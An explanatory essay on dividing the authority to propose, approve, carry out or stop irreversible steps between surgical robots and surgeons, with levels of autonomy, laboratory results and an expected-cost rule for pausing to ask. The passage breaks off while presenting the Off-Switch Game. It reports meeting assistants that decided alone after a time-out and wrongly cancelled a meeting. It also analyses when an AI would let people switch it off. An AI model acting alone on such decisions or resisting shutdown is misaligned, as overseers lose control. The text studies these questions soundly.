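# How much independent authority an AI should take during irreversible physical procedures

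## Irreversible steps and the kinds of authority a machine can hold

A surgical robot holds instruments and moves them inside or against a patient's body. Hospitals have used such robots widely since the early 2000s, and with most of them a surgeon directs every movement through hand controls. Research groups have also built robots that plan and perform parts of an operation by themselves. As with cars, aircraft and defibrillators, the question is whether the machine may take an irreversible step alone or should wait for a person to confirm it. The answer depends on what cannot be undone and which part of the decision the machine makes.

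### What makes a step irreversible

An irreversible step is an action that, if wrong, would cause harm that nobody could undo or notice in time to undo. The definition concerns the harm a mistake would do to the patient rather than permanence alone, because surgeons routinely make permanent cuts, and a correct cut is the purpose of the operation. A mistake can be irreversible in three ways.

A step is irreversible in the plainest sense when the physical act cannot be undone. A severed duct does not rejoin when the scissors open, and a robot cannot restore bone it has milled away to seat an implant.

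A mistake can also stay hidden until it is too late to correct. A surgeon who removes a tumour also takes a rim of healthy tissue, and if the blade cuts through that rim into the tumour, cancer cells may stay behind in a wound that looks clean. Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, contrast this with a badly placed stitch or clip, which the surgical team can see. Often nobody discovers the bad cut until a pathologist examines the specimen hours or days later.

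In other cases repair is possible but does harm of its own. Gallbladder surgery is a well-documented example. The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. A side tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. To remove the gallbladder, a surgeon closes and cuts the cystic duct and the small artery near it. According to the review *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, most major bile duct injuries start when the surgeon mistakes the common bile duct, or a stray branch, for the cystic duct, then clips and cuts it.

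Another surgeon can repair the damage by trimming the duct back to healthy tissue and joining it to the bowel. This is done within four or five days if the patient is stable and free of inflammation, and otherwise after a longer wait. *Critical View of Safety Minimizes Risk of Bile Duct Injury* (Peregrin, 2025) puts the rate of injury at about 3 per 1,000 operations, or 2,000 to 3,000 people a year among the 750,000 to 1 million who have their gallbladders removed in the United States. They may face repeated interventions, and mortality as high as 20.8%. Sources disagree on how far that exceeds the normal death rate for people their age. Peregrin gives an excess of 8.8%, while the multi-society guideline from SAGES, the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, gives more than 8.8-fold. The matching digits suggest that somebody miscopied a figure.

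One wrong cut can be irreversible in all three ways. Cutting through the common bile duct is permanent, repairing it causes further harm, and sometimes the surgeon does not recognise the injury until the patient falls ill after the operation. The distinction still matters because the three call for different protection. A person watching a robot may notice that it is about to clip the wrong tube, but is much less likely to notice an error that looks like a correct step.

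### Four kinds of authority

Authority here means the right to propose, approve, carry out or stop an action. A machine can hold any one of these rights without the others.

Software that only makes suggestions already exists for gallbladder surgery. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review, describes a research tool that marks safe and dangerous zones for dissection. The surgeon looks at the zones and does everything else.

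A machine can grant or withhold permission for an act that a person carries out. The defibrillators on the walls of airports and stations work this way. A bystander attaches the pads, and the device analyses the heart rhythm. On the common semi-automatic models, the shock button works only if the device has found a rhythm that a shock can treat. If it has, the bystander presses the button.

Some robots for bone, spine and brain surgery carry out a plan but have no authority to approve it. The surgeon plans a trajectory from scans beforehand, and the robot positions or guides the tool along it. Several of these systems also enforce a virtual boundary. When the surgeon moves the tool and the system just blocks it at the edge of the planned area, the machine has authority only to stop the tool.

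The kidney robot that Kilmer and colleagues built divides these rights finely. It removes tumours from phantoms, which are artificial organs made for tests. Before each stage of cutting, the robot takes a depth image of the surface, estimates where the tumour lies underneath and plans a path. A person views the path on a screen and either approves it or has the robot take a new image and plan again. The robot then moves the cutting needle, but a person has to switch on the cutting current by hand because the power unit is not programmable. An assistant can pull the power cable or block outside commands to the arms. The supervisor can also shut down the control program, and a watchdog in the arm's own software then brings the arm to a controlled stop within milliseconds.

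Regulators have begun to use a similar vocabulary. A discussion paper on generative AI from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts functions into four grades, according to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*: those that give no direction, those that direct an action, those that act under a health professional's supervision, and those that act with full autonomy. A separate axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The grades correspond fairly well to proposing and carrying out, but there is no separate grade for a machine that can only stop a person, which is one reason to keep the four rights distinct.

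### Teleoperation, supervision and safe hold

Most surgical robots in hospitals work by teleoperation. The surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of controls, and the robot's arms copy the movements at the patient's side in real time, often scaling them down and filtering out tremor. The surgeon proposes, approves and stops every motion. In telesurgery, the surgeon is often hundreds of miles from the patient (Kelly, 2026, *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*), but the robot has no more independence than it does when the surgeon is nearby.

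A supervisor watches an autonomous system and can approve, reject or stop what it does, but does not steer the tool. Unlike the surgeon at the console, who learns of a problem while doing the work, a supervisor has to spot it by watching.

Rejecting or stopping an action is only useful if the machine has a safe hold, a state in which it can wait without the patient or surroundings getting worse. When an assistant disables the kidney robot's arms, they keep supporting their own weight and the tools stay in place, which is a good hold mechanically. Whether it is safe depends on the patient, because surgeons usually clamp the kidney's blood supply before they cut, and harm to the kidney increases with every minute it goes without blood. The robot could wait for hours on a phantom, but only for a limited time in a patient. Asking for confirmation would use up some of that time.

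### A worked example: clipping and cutting in gallbladder removal

*Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (2024) lists eleven main steps in a robotic gallbladder removal. The first six expose and free the cystic duct and artery. Steps seven to nine clip and divide the duct and artery, and the last two detach the gallbladder from the liver and take it out.

Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ImitateCholec*, split the clip-and-cut phase in the middle into 17 tasks so that they could record people performing each one by teleoperation and train robots on the recordings. They worked ex vivo, on pig gallbladders removed from the body with the liver still attached. The table groups the 17 tasks and gives one way of dividing the authority over them.

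| Tasks | Action | Can anyone undo it? | Who could hold authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grasp the neck of the gallbladder and pull it taut | Yes, by letting go | The machine could propose and carry it out alone, with a surgeon able to stop it |
| 2, 4, 6 | Put three clips on the left tube, usually the cystic duct: two low down, one at the top | Yes, until the clip latches; after that only in part | The machine could choose the spot and place the clip; a surgeon could approve before the first one |
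| 8 | Cut the left tube | No | The machine could propose the cut; a surgeon could approve it or make it by hand; a stop works only until the blades close |
| 10, 12, 14 | Put three clips on the right tube, usually the cystic artery | As for the left tube | As for the left tube |
| 16 | Cut the right tube | No | As for the first cut |
| 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 | Withdraw to a home position to reload a clip or change the tool | Yes | The machine alone; a convenient moment to consult the surgeon |

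Nine of the 17 tasks are freely reversible, two are irreversible, and the six that place clips are partly reversible. A surgeon can often remove a clip from the wrong tube, but the clip may already have crushed the duct wall. A system that asked for approval before placing the first clip on each tube and before cutting each tube would interrupt the surgeon four times in 17 tasks.

Most of the motion in an irreversible task is harmless. Hansen and colleagues used this to collect more than 18,000 demonstrations from only 34 gallbladders. For most recordings they used clips with the latch disabled, and they placed the scissors around the tube without closing them fully. A clip locked or the blades cut only in the final repetition. Until that point, an error in aim causes only a delay. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on these recordings, and it completed the clipping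 and cutting phase on eight gallbladders it had not encountered before, without human intervention. A video on the project's page, also titled *SRT-H* (2025), shows the robot's clip applier heading for both tubes at once and then correcting to one.

At the end of each withdrawal, the operator relaxes the pull on the gallbladder's neck, because continued tension can damage the tissue. It is therefore better for the robot to wait at the home position at the end of task 3 than to stop in the middle of task 4, with the neck stretched. The phase has eight fairly good safe holds, and a designer who wants the robot to ask a question would do well to put it at one of them.

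Surgeons already have a checkpoint for gallbladder removal. SAGES's *Strategies for Minimizing Bile Duct Injuries* advises a momentary pause before clipping or cutting any duct, to confirm the "critical view of safety". The surgeon has this view after clearing fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the ducts and the liver, separating the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and seeing exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. If inflammation makes that view impossible, SAGES advises stopping and finishing another way, for instance by removing only part of the gallbladder. L. Michael Brunt, a surgeon whom Peregrin interviewed, describes the pause as a fresh look "before you burn your bridges". Guideline Central's *Prevention of Bile Duct Injury During Cholecystectomy* records that the guideline's panel found too little evidence for a formal recommendation and suggested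 the pause based on expert opinion.

The position of that checkpoint fits how injuries happen. The scissors do the permanent damage in task 8, but a wrong cut usually results from misidentifying the tubes before task 1. In the recordings of Hansen and colleagues, people had already identified the tubes. They dissected the tissue until both were in plain view, and they excluded about 10% of the specimens for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. The task list refers to a "left tube" and a "right tube", which are "typically" the duct and the artery. Peregrin cites an expert suggestion that only about half of human patients have typical ducts outside the liver. A robot that clips and cuts the left tube flawlessly in these specimens has shown that it can carry out the step, but not that it could be trusted to propose which tube to cut, because the preparation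 and selection of the specimens had largely removed that difficulty.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* notes that most commercial surgical robots still count as having no autonomy, so in an ordinary robotic operation the surgeon holds all four kinds of authority throughout. The exceptions are mostly devices that carry out a plan a clinician has approved, as in bone surgery, laser eye surgery and focused radiation treatment. Bone suits this arrangement because it keeps its shape, so a plan based on an earlier scan still fits, whereas a kidney or gallbladder stretches and shifts when pulled.

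Robots that work more independently on soft organs remain largely in the laboratory. *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates another part of gallbladder removal, separating the gallbladder from the liver, and was tested ex vivo on pig livers. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot went further and joined sections of bowel in four pigs, with more even stitches than those of expert surgeons, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*.

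The test material limits what such results can establish. Kilmer and colleagues chose phantoms because they could cast them from real patients' scans, repeat the same tumour exactly and cut them with electric current. By contrast, a kidney outside the body loses its internal pressure, collapses, and tears before it can hold an artificial tumour of realistic size. Ex vivo tissue does have natural variety that a cast lacks. Neither material has its own circulation, so the gallbladder robot's team used red dye to imitate blood. A wrong cut in either one harms nobody, which makes both suitable for counting errors but poor at showing how an error would harm a patient.

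Public money is moving autonomous surgery towards clinical use. Wachs (2026), in *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*, describes an ARPA-H programme to speed the development of autonomous surgical robots. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, also helped to pay for the kidney robot. On 2 December 2026 the FDA opened a two-day public workshop, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (FDA, 2026), on how to weigh the benefits and risks of devices that act autonomously or under remote control.

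## Levels of autonomy, and why a level does not settle who decides a cut

Surgeons, engineers and regulators often rate a surgical robot's independence with a single number. The usual scale comes from *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), which proposed it because cars had such levels and medical robots did not. It runs from Level 0, where the machine only follows commands, to Level 5, where it performs a whole operation without a human. People can use a robot's level to compare it with other machines, but not to determine who decides on a particular cut, because robots at the same level can do very different things to a patient, and one robot can have far more authority over some steps than over others.

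### The six levels

The table lists a device for each level that has one. The classifications of the devices at Levels 2 and 3 come from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024).

| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements, perhaps scaling them down | Da Vinci, the dominant teleoperated robot |
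| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restrains the tool while the surgeon keeps continuous control | Mako, a hand-guided robot for joint replacement |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs a specific task that a person starts | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates a plan, then performs it once a person has selected or approved it | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
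| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, like a trainee surgeon | No cleared device |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation with no human | No cleared device |

The surgeon controls the robot continuously at Level 1 but only occasionally at Level 2. In Yang and colleagues' example of Level 2, the surgeon indicates where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews while the surgeon watches and steps in if necessary. The main change from Level 2 to Level 3 is who draws up the plan. At both levels, a person can hold the right to approve a cut that the machine carries out, so moving from Level 2 to Level 3 may give the machine no more authority over the cut.

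Experts also disagree about where to place a given device. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, puts the da Vinci and most other commercial robots at Level 0. Lee and colleagues put the da Vinci at Level 1, because their version of the scale has no Level 0. The disagreement over bone-milling robots is more substantial. Lee and colleagues rate the TSolution One at Level 3, whereas *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) puts such robots at Level 4, because the machine removes the bone by itself once the surgeon has validated the plan. *Surgery 4.0* also says that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators work at Level 5 "in all but name", since they sense, decide and act for years with no clinician involved.

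Attanasio and colleagues distinguish automatic machines, which behave predictably and fail if conditions change too much, from autonomous ones, which can make a new plan. A milling robot is highly automatic but not very autonomous. Its autonomy rating depends on whether the rater counts the physical work it does or the decisions it makes.

### How many cleared robots reach each level

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records and identified 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 42 (86%) were at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2 and three (6%) at Level 3, the highest level found. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical test data in their submissions: all three at Level 3, three of the four at Level 2 and 13 of the 42 at Level 1.

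A robot's level is a poor guide to the harm it could do. At Level 2, the Senhance can move its camera automatically, and the AquaBeam destroys prostate tissue with a water jet. A misdirected camera wastes a few seconds, while a misdirected water jet can permanently injure the patient. Level 3 is just as mixed, and includes the bone-milling robot, a system that proposes a prostate biopsy plan and positions the needle guide, and a robot that harvests hair follicles for transplants.

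The count stops in December 2023, so it is safest to treat it as a picture of the market at that time. More recent writing still relies on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, repeats the figures of 86% and 6%. It also describes the Level 3 robots as capable of tasks such as suturing, although none of the three that Lee and colleagues list does any suturing.

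Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to stress that the surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments. Lee and colleagues point out that that description no longer fits the most independent devices the agency has cleared. Those devices instead limit risk by requiring the surgeon to review the plan and decide what the robot should do.

### Grading each function separately

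In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with automation, proposed grading a machine separately on four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A semi-automatic defibrillator would score high on analysis and low on carrying out the shock, a difference that a single level would not show.

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, applied a similar idea to medical devices in its technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, explain that the report describes a device's degree of autonomy through four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. The first three correspond closely to the rights to propose, approve and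 carry out an action. The fourth, monitoring, covers what happens while the action is under way. It differs from the right to stop, since an alarm can monitor a cut without being able to interrupt it.

Lee and colleagues criticise the technical report for concentrating on technical measures and neglecting how surgeons and robots work together. Nagy and Haidegger address a different gap by adding two five-point scales to the level of autonomy, one for how realistic and changeable the surroundings are and one for how much understanding the task demands. Suturing scores 4 for the task, and stopping acute bleeding scores 5. These scales help show how impressive a demonstration is, but none of them measures whether anyone could undo a mistake.

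### Robots that cut to an approved plan

The AquaBeam treats benign enlargement of the prostate. According to a letter about insurance coverage from its maker, PROCEPT BioRobotics (2022), the surgeon views the gland by ultrasound and outlines the tissue to remove on a computer console, avoiding the bladder neck, the ejaculatory ducts and the muscle that holds back urine. The machine then moves a high-velocity water jet through the outlined tissue, cutting up to 2.4 cm deep. According to the device summary on the website of Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, the surgeon follows progress through a scope and on ultrasound, and the equipment includes a foot pedal.

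With the TSolution One, the surgeon uses a planning workstation to position the implant on a three-dimensional model of the patient's bones. Before cutting starts, the surgeon must also register the anatomy by matching the model to the actual bone. The robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor, holding a control called a pendant. The surgeon approves the whole shape in advance and does not decide on individual passes of the tool.

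The right to stop is more useful with these machines than with a robot that closes scissors, because a milling tool or a water jet removes tissue gradually, whereas scissors sever a duct almost at once. A surgeon who interrupts the work cannot restore the tissue already removed, but can prevent further loss. This helps only if the surgeon can see that something is wrong, and if the machine perfectly follows an outline that is in the wrong place, its movements will look correct.

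Commercial knee robots have little ability to notice such a problem themselves. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as following preplanned paths under continuous supervision, with limited means of perceiving changes during the operation. The paper presents an experimental system, trained on recordings of 21 knee operations, that chooses its next action from scans, video and tracking data. It issues commands to move, align or cut, and the software blocks any cut command until the tool has a valid alignment. In seven bench trials on an artificial knee, the average success rate over the six standard cuts was 86%. That is far too low for a patient, but the block on cutting is useful because it gives the software less freedom over the irreversible command than over the others. The block does not protect against a bad plan, because a tool can be correctly aligned with the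 wrong surface.

### STAR and SRT-H

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) tracked soft tissue to account for its movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an account of later work by some of the same researchers, describes how STAR's special endoscope followed fluorescent markers on the bowel while software planned stitches on the bowel's surface. Hand-written rules set the order of actions. STAR operated on a live pig through keyhole incisions in 2022, New Atlas reported.

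The results were good, but suturing is a forgiving task because a surgeon who sees a misplaced stitch can usually replace it. The serious danger is a leak that appears days later. STAR's success in live animals is therefore good evidence that a robot can work on moving tissue, but weaker evidence that it should decide where to cut.

SRT-H, the gallbladder robot that Kim and colleagues built, learned from recordings of people instead of following hand-written rules. It divides the work between a planner and a motion policy. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the planner processes the five latest endoscope frames every three seconds. It then produces an instruction for the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, and a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right. It also sets a flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself. The motion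 policy receives the correction if the flag is on and the task instruction otherwise. It uses that instruction and images from the endoscope and two wrist cameras to generate about two seconds of arm movement.

To teach recovery, Kim and colleagues deliberately put the robot into awkward situations, such as a missed grasp, and recorded people recovering from them. This training seems to have mattered a great deal. SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of the eight pig gallbladders, but corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. The planner chose the right next task 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was necessary 95% of the time. It picked the right corrective movement, out of 18 kinds, 70% of the time. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools.

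The robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though it moved its arms less and more smoothly. Axel Krieger, one of its developers, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran it slowly so that people could intervene, and that they had compared it with only one surgeon. The team modified the instruments for this comparison so that the surgeon and the robot could use the same tissue without really clipping or cutting it. The comparison therefore measured speed and movement but did not measure whose cuts were better.

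Self-correction also cannot undo an irreversible step. The recoveries in the team's videos, such as the clip applier's change from two tubes to one, all happen before any damage. Scissors could cut the wrong tube between two runs of the planner, and a corrective instruction three seconds later would be useless. Kim and colleagues describe the aim as recovering from small, non-critical mistakes, and they note that longer procedures are more likely to fail. If each of 17 tasks had an independent 99% chance of success, the whole sequence would have only about an 84% chance.

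Kim and colleagues call their result "step-level autonomy". SRT-H could reasonably be at Level 2 on the scale, because it performs a set part of an operation that people start. But Attanasio and colleagues use Level 3 for a robot that determines which task to do next from its own understanding of the scene, as SRT-H's planner does.

### Live animals in 2026

In September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues reported in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* that a learned system had removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. They trained it on 849 recordings of a surgeon operating by hand on four other rabbits. As far as the team knows, no learned system had previously fired an electrosurgical tool, which cuts with electric current, in a live animal.

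The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any time. The surgeon also pressed a key to tell the robot which phase it was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting. The team had wanted software to recognise the phase from the video, but its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time. Yee and colleagues therefore do not claim full autonomy. Within each phase the robot chose its own movements and requested the current, and in the three successful operations nobody touched the instruments between the first approach and the end of the cut.

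The current had five safeguards. It could fire only if the request was strong enough and occurred twice in a row, the jaw of the cutting instrument was closed, the system was armed, and an interlock under the operator's control permitted it. Before using the system on live rabbits, the team also set stricter limits for dangerous errors than for harmless ones. On recordings kept back from training, the system could fire the current wrongly at a rate of at most 5%, but could miss a needed firing at a rate of up to 30%. The looser limit makes sense because a missed firing usually causes a short delay. The measured rates were 1.9% for wrong firings and 3.2% for missed ones.

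In the fourth rabbit, the robot's left arm started in an awkward position, and an automatic limit stopped it before the learned system could act. The surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation with no visible abnormality. These results are more informative than work on removed organs, but they come from one day's work on four animals, and a surgeon had set up each operation.

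*World First* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that surgeons operated humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from live pigs. Because surgeons controlled them, the robots belong at Level 0 with the da Vinci, although the result is easy to misread as showing more autonomy.

The next table divides up the authority over the cut in four of these systems.

| System | Level | Who proposes the cut | Who approves it | Who carries it out | Who can stop it |
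|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AquaBeam | 2 | Surgeon, by marking an outline | Surgeon | Machine | Surgeon |
| TSolution One | 3, or 4 for Gumbs and colleagues | Surgeon and planning software | Surgeon | Machine | Surgeon |
| SRT-H in the laboratory | 2 or 3 | Machine | Nobody | Machine | Researchers |
| Rabbit appendix robot | 2, arguably | Surgeon chooses the phase; machine requests the current | Surgeon, through the phase key and interlock | Machine | Surgeon and automatic limits |

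In every row the machine carries out the cut. The large difference is in the approval column, and the level does not predict it.

### Does authority have to be set step by step?

The argument against relying on levels is that a level describes a whole system, while irreversibility varies from step to step, so authority must be set for each step. The conclusion is roughly right, but the argument needs some revision.

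Yang and colleagues define Level 2 by the task, so a manufacturer could rate each task separately instead of giving the whole system one level. In practice, people rate whole devices. Lee and colleagues give each robot one level, which can reflect a minor function such as moving the camera. Rating each task would be an improvement, but it would still leave out who approves the cut and how bad a mistake would be.

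The evidence supports the claim that irreversibility varies from step to step. In the gallbladder sequence, two of the 17 tasks are fully irreversible. In the three rabbit procedures that the robot completed, it had control for about 66 seconds in total, and the current was on for about 11 of those seconds. But an easily corrected step can determine whether a later cut is right. A surgeon can repeat the registration of a bone robot as often as necessary before milling begins, but an error that remains will displace every cut that follows, and safeguards that apply only during cutting would miss it.

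Even if both premises are true, it does not follow that authority must vary. A hospital could apply the rule that suits the most dangerous step to the whole operation, which is roughly what happens when a surgeon directs every movement of a da Vinci. This would be consistent, but it would give up any benefit from letting a machine do the harmless parts, so the argument depends on those benefits being real. Krieger expects robots to help with rising caseloads and with surgeons' tiredness late in the day. This is plausible, but a developer's prediction is not evidence that patients do better.

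It would be better to settle authority for each decision that could cause irreversible harm than for each step, and to ask again when the facts behind the last approval have changed. Milling a bone takes many small passes, but one approval from the surgeon can cover them all as long as the bone stays where the plan assumes it is. A soft organ shifts as the robot cuts it, so the kidney-tumour robot asks for approval again before each stage.

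### Whether regulators and buyers need one label

Regulators and hospital buyers might object that a list of decisions is impractical and that they need one label. The category regulators choose has large consequences. Yang and colleagues cite a survey which found that bringing a device to market cost an average of about $31 million through the FDA's ordinary clearance route and $94 million through its most demanding one. A manufacturer has to know early which route applies.

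The FDA already combines a single label with specific conditions, though the label is based on risk rather than level of autonomy. It regulates surgical robots as Class II, or moderate risk, whether they are at Level 1 or Level 3. When it put water-jet systems for the prostate into that class in December 2017, it also imposed special controls for that type of device. One of them, reproduced in Innolitics' *AQUABEAM System*, requires the labelling to summarise the clinical results, including adverse events. The FDA could keep the class and add a similar requirement to state who approves each irreversible decision.

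Buyers have a better case for wanting a level. Gumbs and colleagues argue that an operating room is safe only when somebody has named, evaluated and governed the level of every tool in it. A level gives a hospital a rough idea of how much supervision a robot needs, but the buyer has to know which scale the manufacturer used, since the same bone robot can be level 3 on one and level 4 on another. A short list of the irreversible decisions and who makes each one would be more useful and would probably fit on a page. If there is room for only one number, it should describe the irreversible step over which the machine has the most authority. A robot that moves only its camera by itself would then have a different level from one that removes tissue by itself.

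## Weighing a pause for confirmation against acting alone

Before an irreversible cut, a robot can either go ahead or wait while a surgeon checks the plan. Waiting may not be safer, because it takes time and the surgeon may approve a bad plan or reject a good one. The pause is worthwhile when its expected harm, meaning the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability, is lower than that of going ahead.

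### The ask-or-act rule

The comparison needs six quantities:

- p, the chance that the planned act is wrong
- L, the loss if the machine carries out a wrong act
- h, the catch rate, or the share of wrong plans that the surgeon rejects
- f, the share of correct plans that the surgeon wrongly rejects
- R, the cost of planning again after a rejection
- D, the cost of waiting for the answer

If the machine acts alone, it causes the loss L whenever the plan is wrong, so the expected cost is pL. If it asks, it incurs D every time. A wrong plan then costs R if the surgeon catches it and L if not. A correct plan costs R if the surgeon wrongly rejects it and nothing more otherwise. The expected cost of asking is therefore:

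D + p[hR + (1 − h)L] + (1 − p)fR

Asking is better when this total is smaller than pL, which simplifies to:

p h (L − R) > D + (1 − p) f R

The left side is the harm that the surgeon's check prevents on average. The right side is the loss the check causes through delay and needlessly redoing good plans.

Some invented values show how the rule works. Let one unit be the harm of keeping the patient waiting for a minute, and let p = 0.02, L = 1000, h = 0.4, f = 0.2, R = 5 and D = 1. The check prevents 0.02 × 0.4 × 995, or about 8.0 units of harm, and adds 1 + 0.98 × 0.2 × 5, or about 2.0, so the machine should ask even though this surgeon misses 60% of bad plans. On average, acting alone causes 20 units of harm and asking causes about 14.

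The answer is easy to reverse:

| Change to the example | Harm prevented | Price of the check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 2.0 | Ask |
| D rises from 1 to 10 | 8.0 | 11.0 | Act |
| p falls from 0.02 to 0.004, with D at 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Act |

The machine should ask whenever its chance of error is above about 0.5% if the wait is one minute, or about 2.8% if the wait is ten minutes. In the original example, asking stops being worthwhile if the surgeon catches fewer than about 10% of bad plans, so a hospital would need to measure that rate.

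The example assumes too little harm from re-planning. R has to include any harm from the new plan, so when L is 1000, an R of 5 allows at most a 0.5% chance that the new plan is wrong. If a surgeon could supply a plan that good with an R of only 5, it would be better for the surgeon to draw up every plan (6 units, including the wait) than for the machine to propose and the surgeon to approve (14 units). If the machine re-plans instead, and is still wrong 2% of the time, R rises to 25. The check then prevents 7.8 units of harm and causes 5.9, mostly by rejecting good plans, so asking is still better, but by a smaller margin.

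### Stopping as a third option

The machine can also abandon the step and leave the surgeon to finish another way, as SAGES advises when inflammation hides the ducts. Suppose this does 100 units of harm, mostly by lengthening the operation, whether or not the plan was right. With the original values, the machine should act alone if p is below 0.5%, ask if p is between 0.5% and about 16%, and stop if p is higher. Stopping is best at higher values of p because the surgeon would approve too many bad plans. If the surgeon caught 90% of them, asking would be best until p reached about 95%.

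*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes the same pattern in a much less dangerous machine. A program called LookOut read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment, and then opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing. Horvitz plotted the expected value of each option as a straight line against that probability. The lines cross at two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut should require a higher probability before opening it.

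LookOut's users could easily close an unwanted calendar, and they knew whether they wanted an appointment. A surgeon looking at a tube on a screen may not know which tube it is. The rule for cutting must therefore include a catch rate, whereas Horvitz could assign a value to asking without one.

### Handing over a decision with a deadline

The harm from waiting usually grows with time. If a robot operating on a kidney pauses for approval while the blood supply is clamped, the answer may take ten seconds or ten minutes, and the length of the wait is unknown when the pause begins.

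Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied this problem with software assistants that managed meetings for a research group. At first, an assistant that had left a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no news. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. This led to what they call dramatic failures. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

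Their solution was to plan the whole sequence of handovers in advance. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent does. The expected value of such a strategy, with a time limit T, is:

∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

Here P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the accumulated loss from waiting. The integral covers every time at which the human might reply, and the last term covers the case of no reply.

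From this, Scerri and colleagues showed that the agent should take the decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of having the human decide. Surprisingly, this means there should be no deadline if each minute of waiting does the same harm and a reply is equally likely in each minute, because a wait that was worthwhile at the start is still worthwhile an hour later. A deadline makes sense when the harm per minute rises or a reply becomes less likely.

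In the surgical example, the check is worth about 7 units before counting the delay. If a reply takes five minutes on average, the machine should keep waiting as long as each minute of delay does less than about 1.4 units of harm. If the harm per minute to a clamped kidney rises the longer it goes without blood, the machine should stop waiting when the harm reaches that rate.

The right limit also depends on where the person is. The assistants' users replied in five minutes on average at their desks, but took an hour when contacted on a handheld device. A surgeon's reply time would need to be measured in the same way, including the time the surgeon takes to understand the situation.

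Designers also have to decide what the machine does if no answer arrives in time. In the example, acting alone is better than stopping only if p is below 10%, so a time-out should not automatically allow the machine to cut. Scerri and colleagues let users forbid their assistants to take particular actions, and a hospital could forbid the machine to cut without an answer. A similar ban would be dangerous when waiting can be fatal, as it can with a defibrillator.

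Giving the person more time to reply can also help. The meeting assistants did this by postponing a meeting, and a gallbladder robot could do it by returning to its home position and relaxing the tissue. In a model that Scerri and colleagues analysed, extra time was most valuable when the chance of a reply was moderate. If the chance is very low, a reply probably will not come even with more time, and if it is very high, the reply will come soon anyway.

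### When deferring to a person pays

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a more abstract version of the choice to determine when an AI system would have reason to let people switch it off. In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to either allow the plan or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure how good the act would be.

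If the human always decides correctly and waiting is free, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Let U be the value of the act to the human, with switching off worth zero. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is:

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)}

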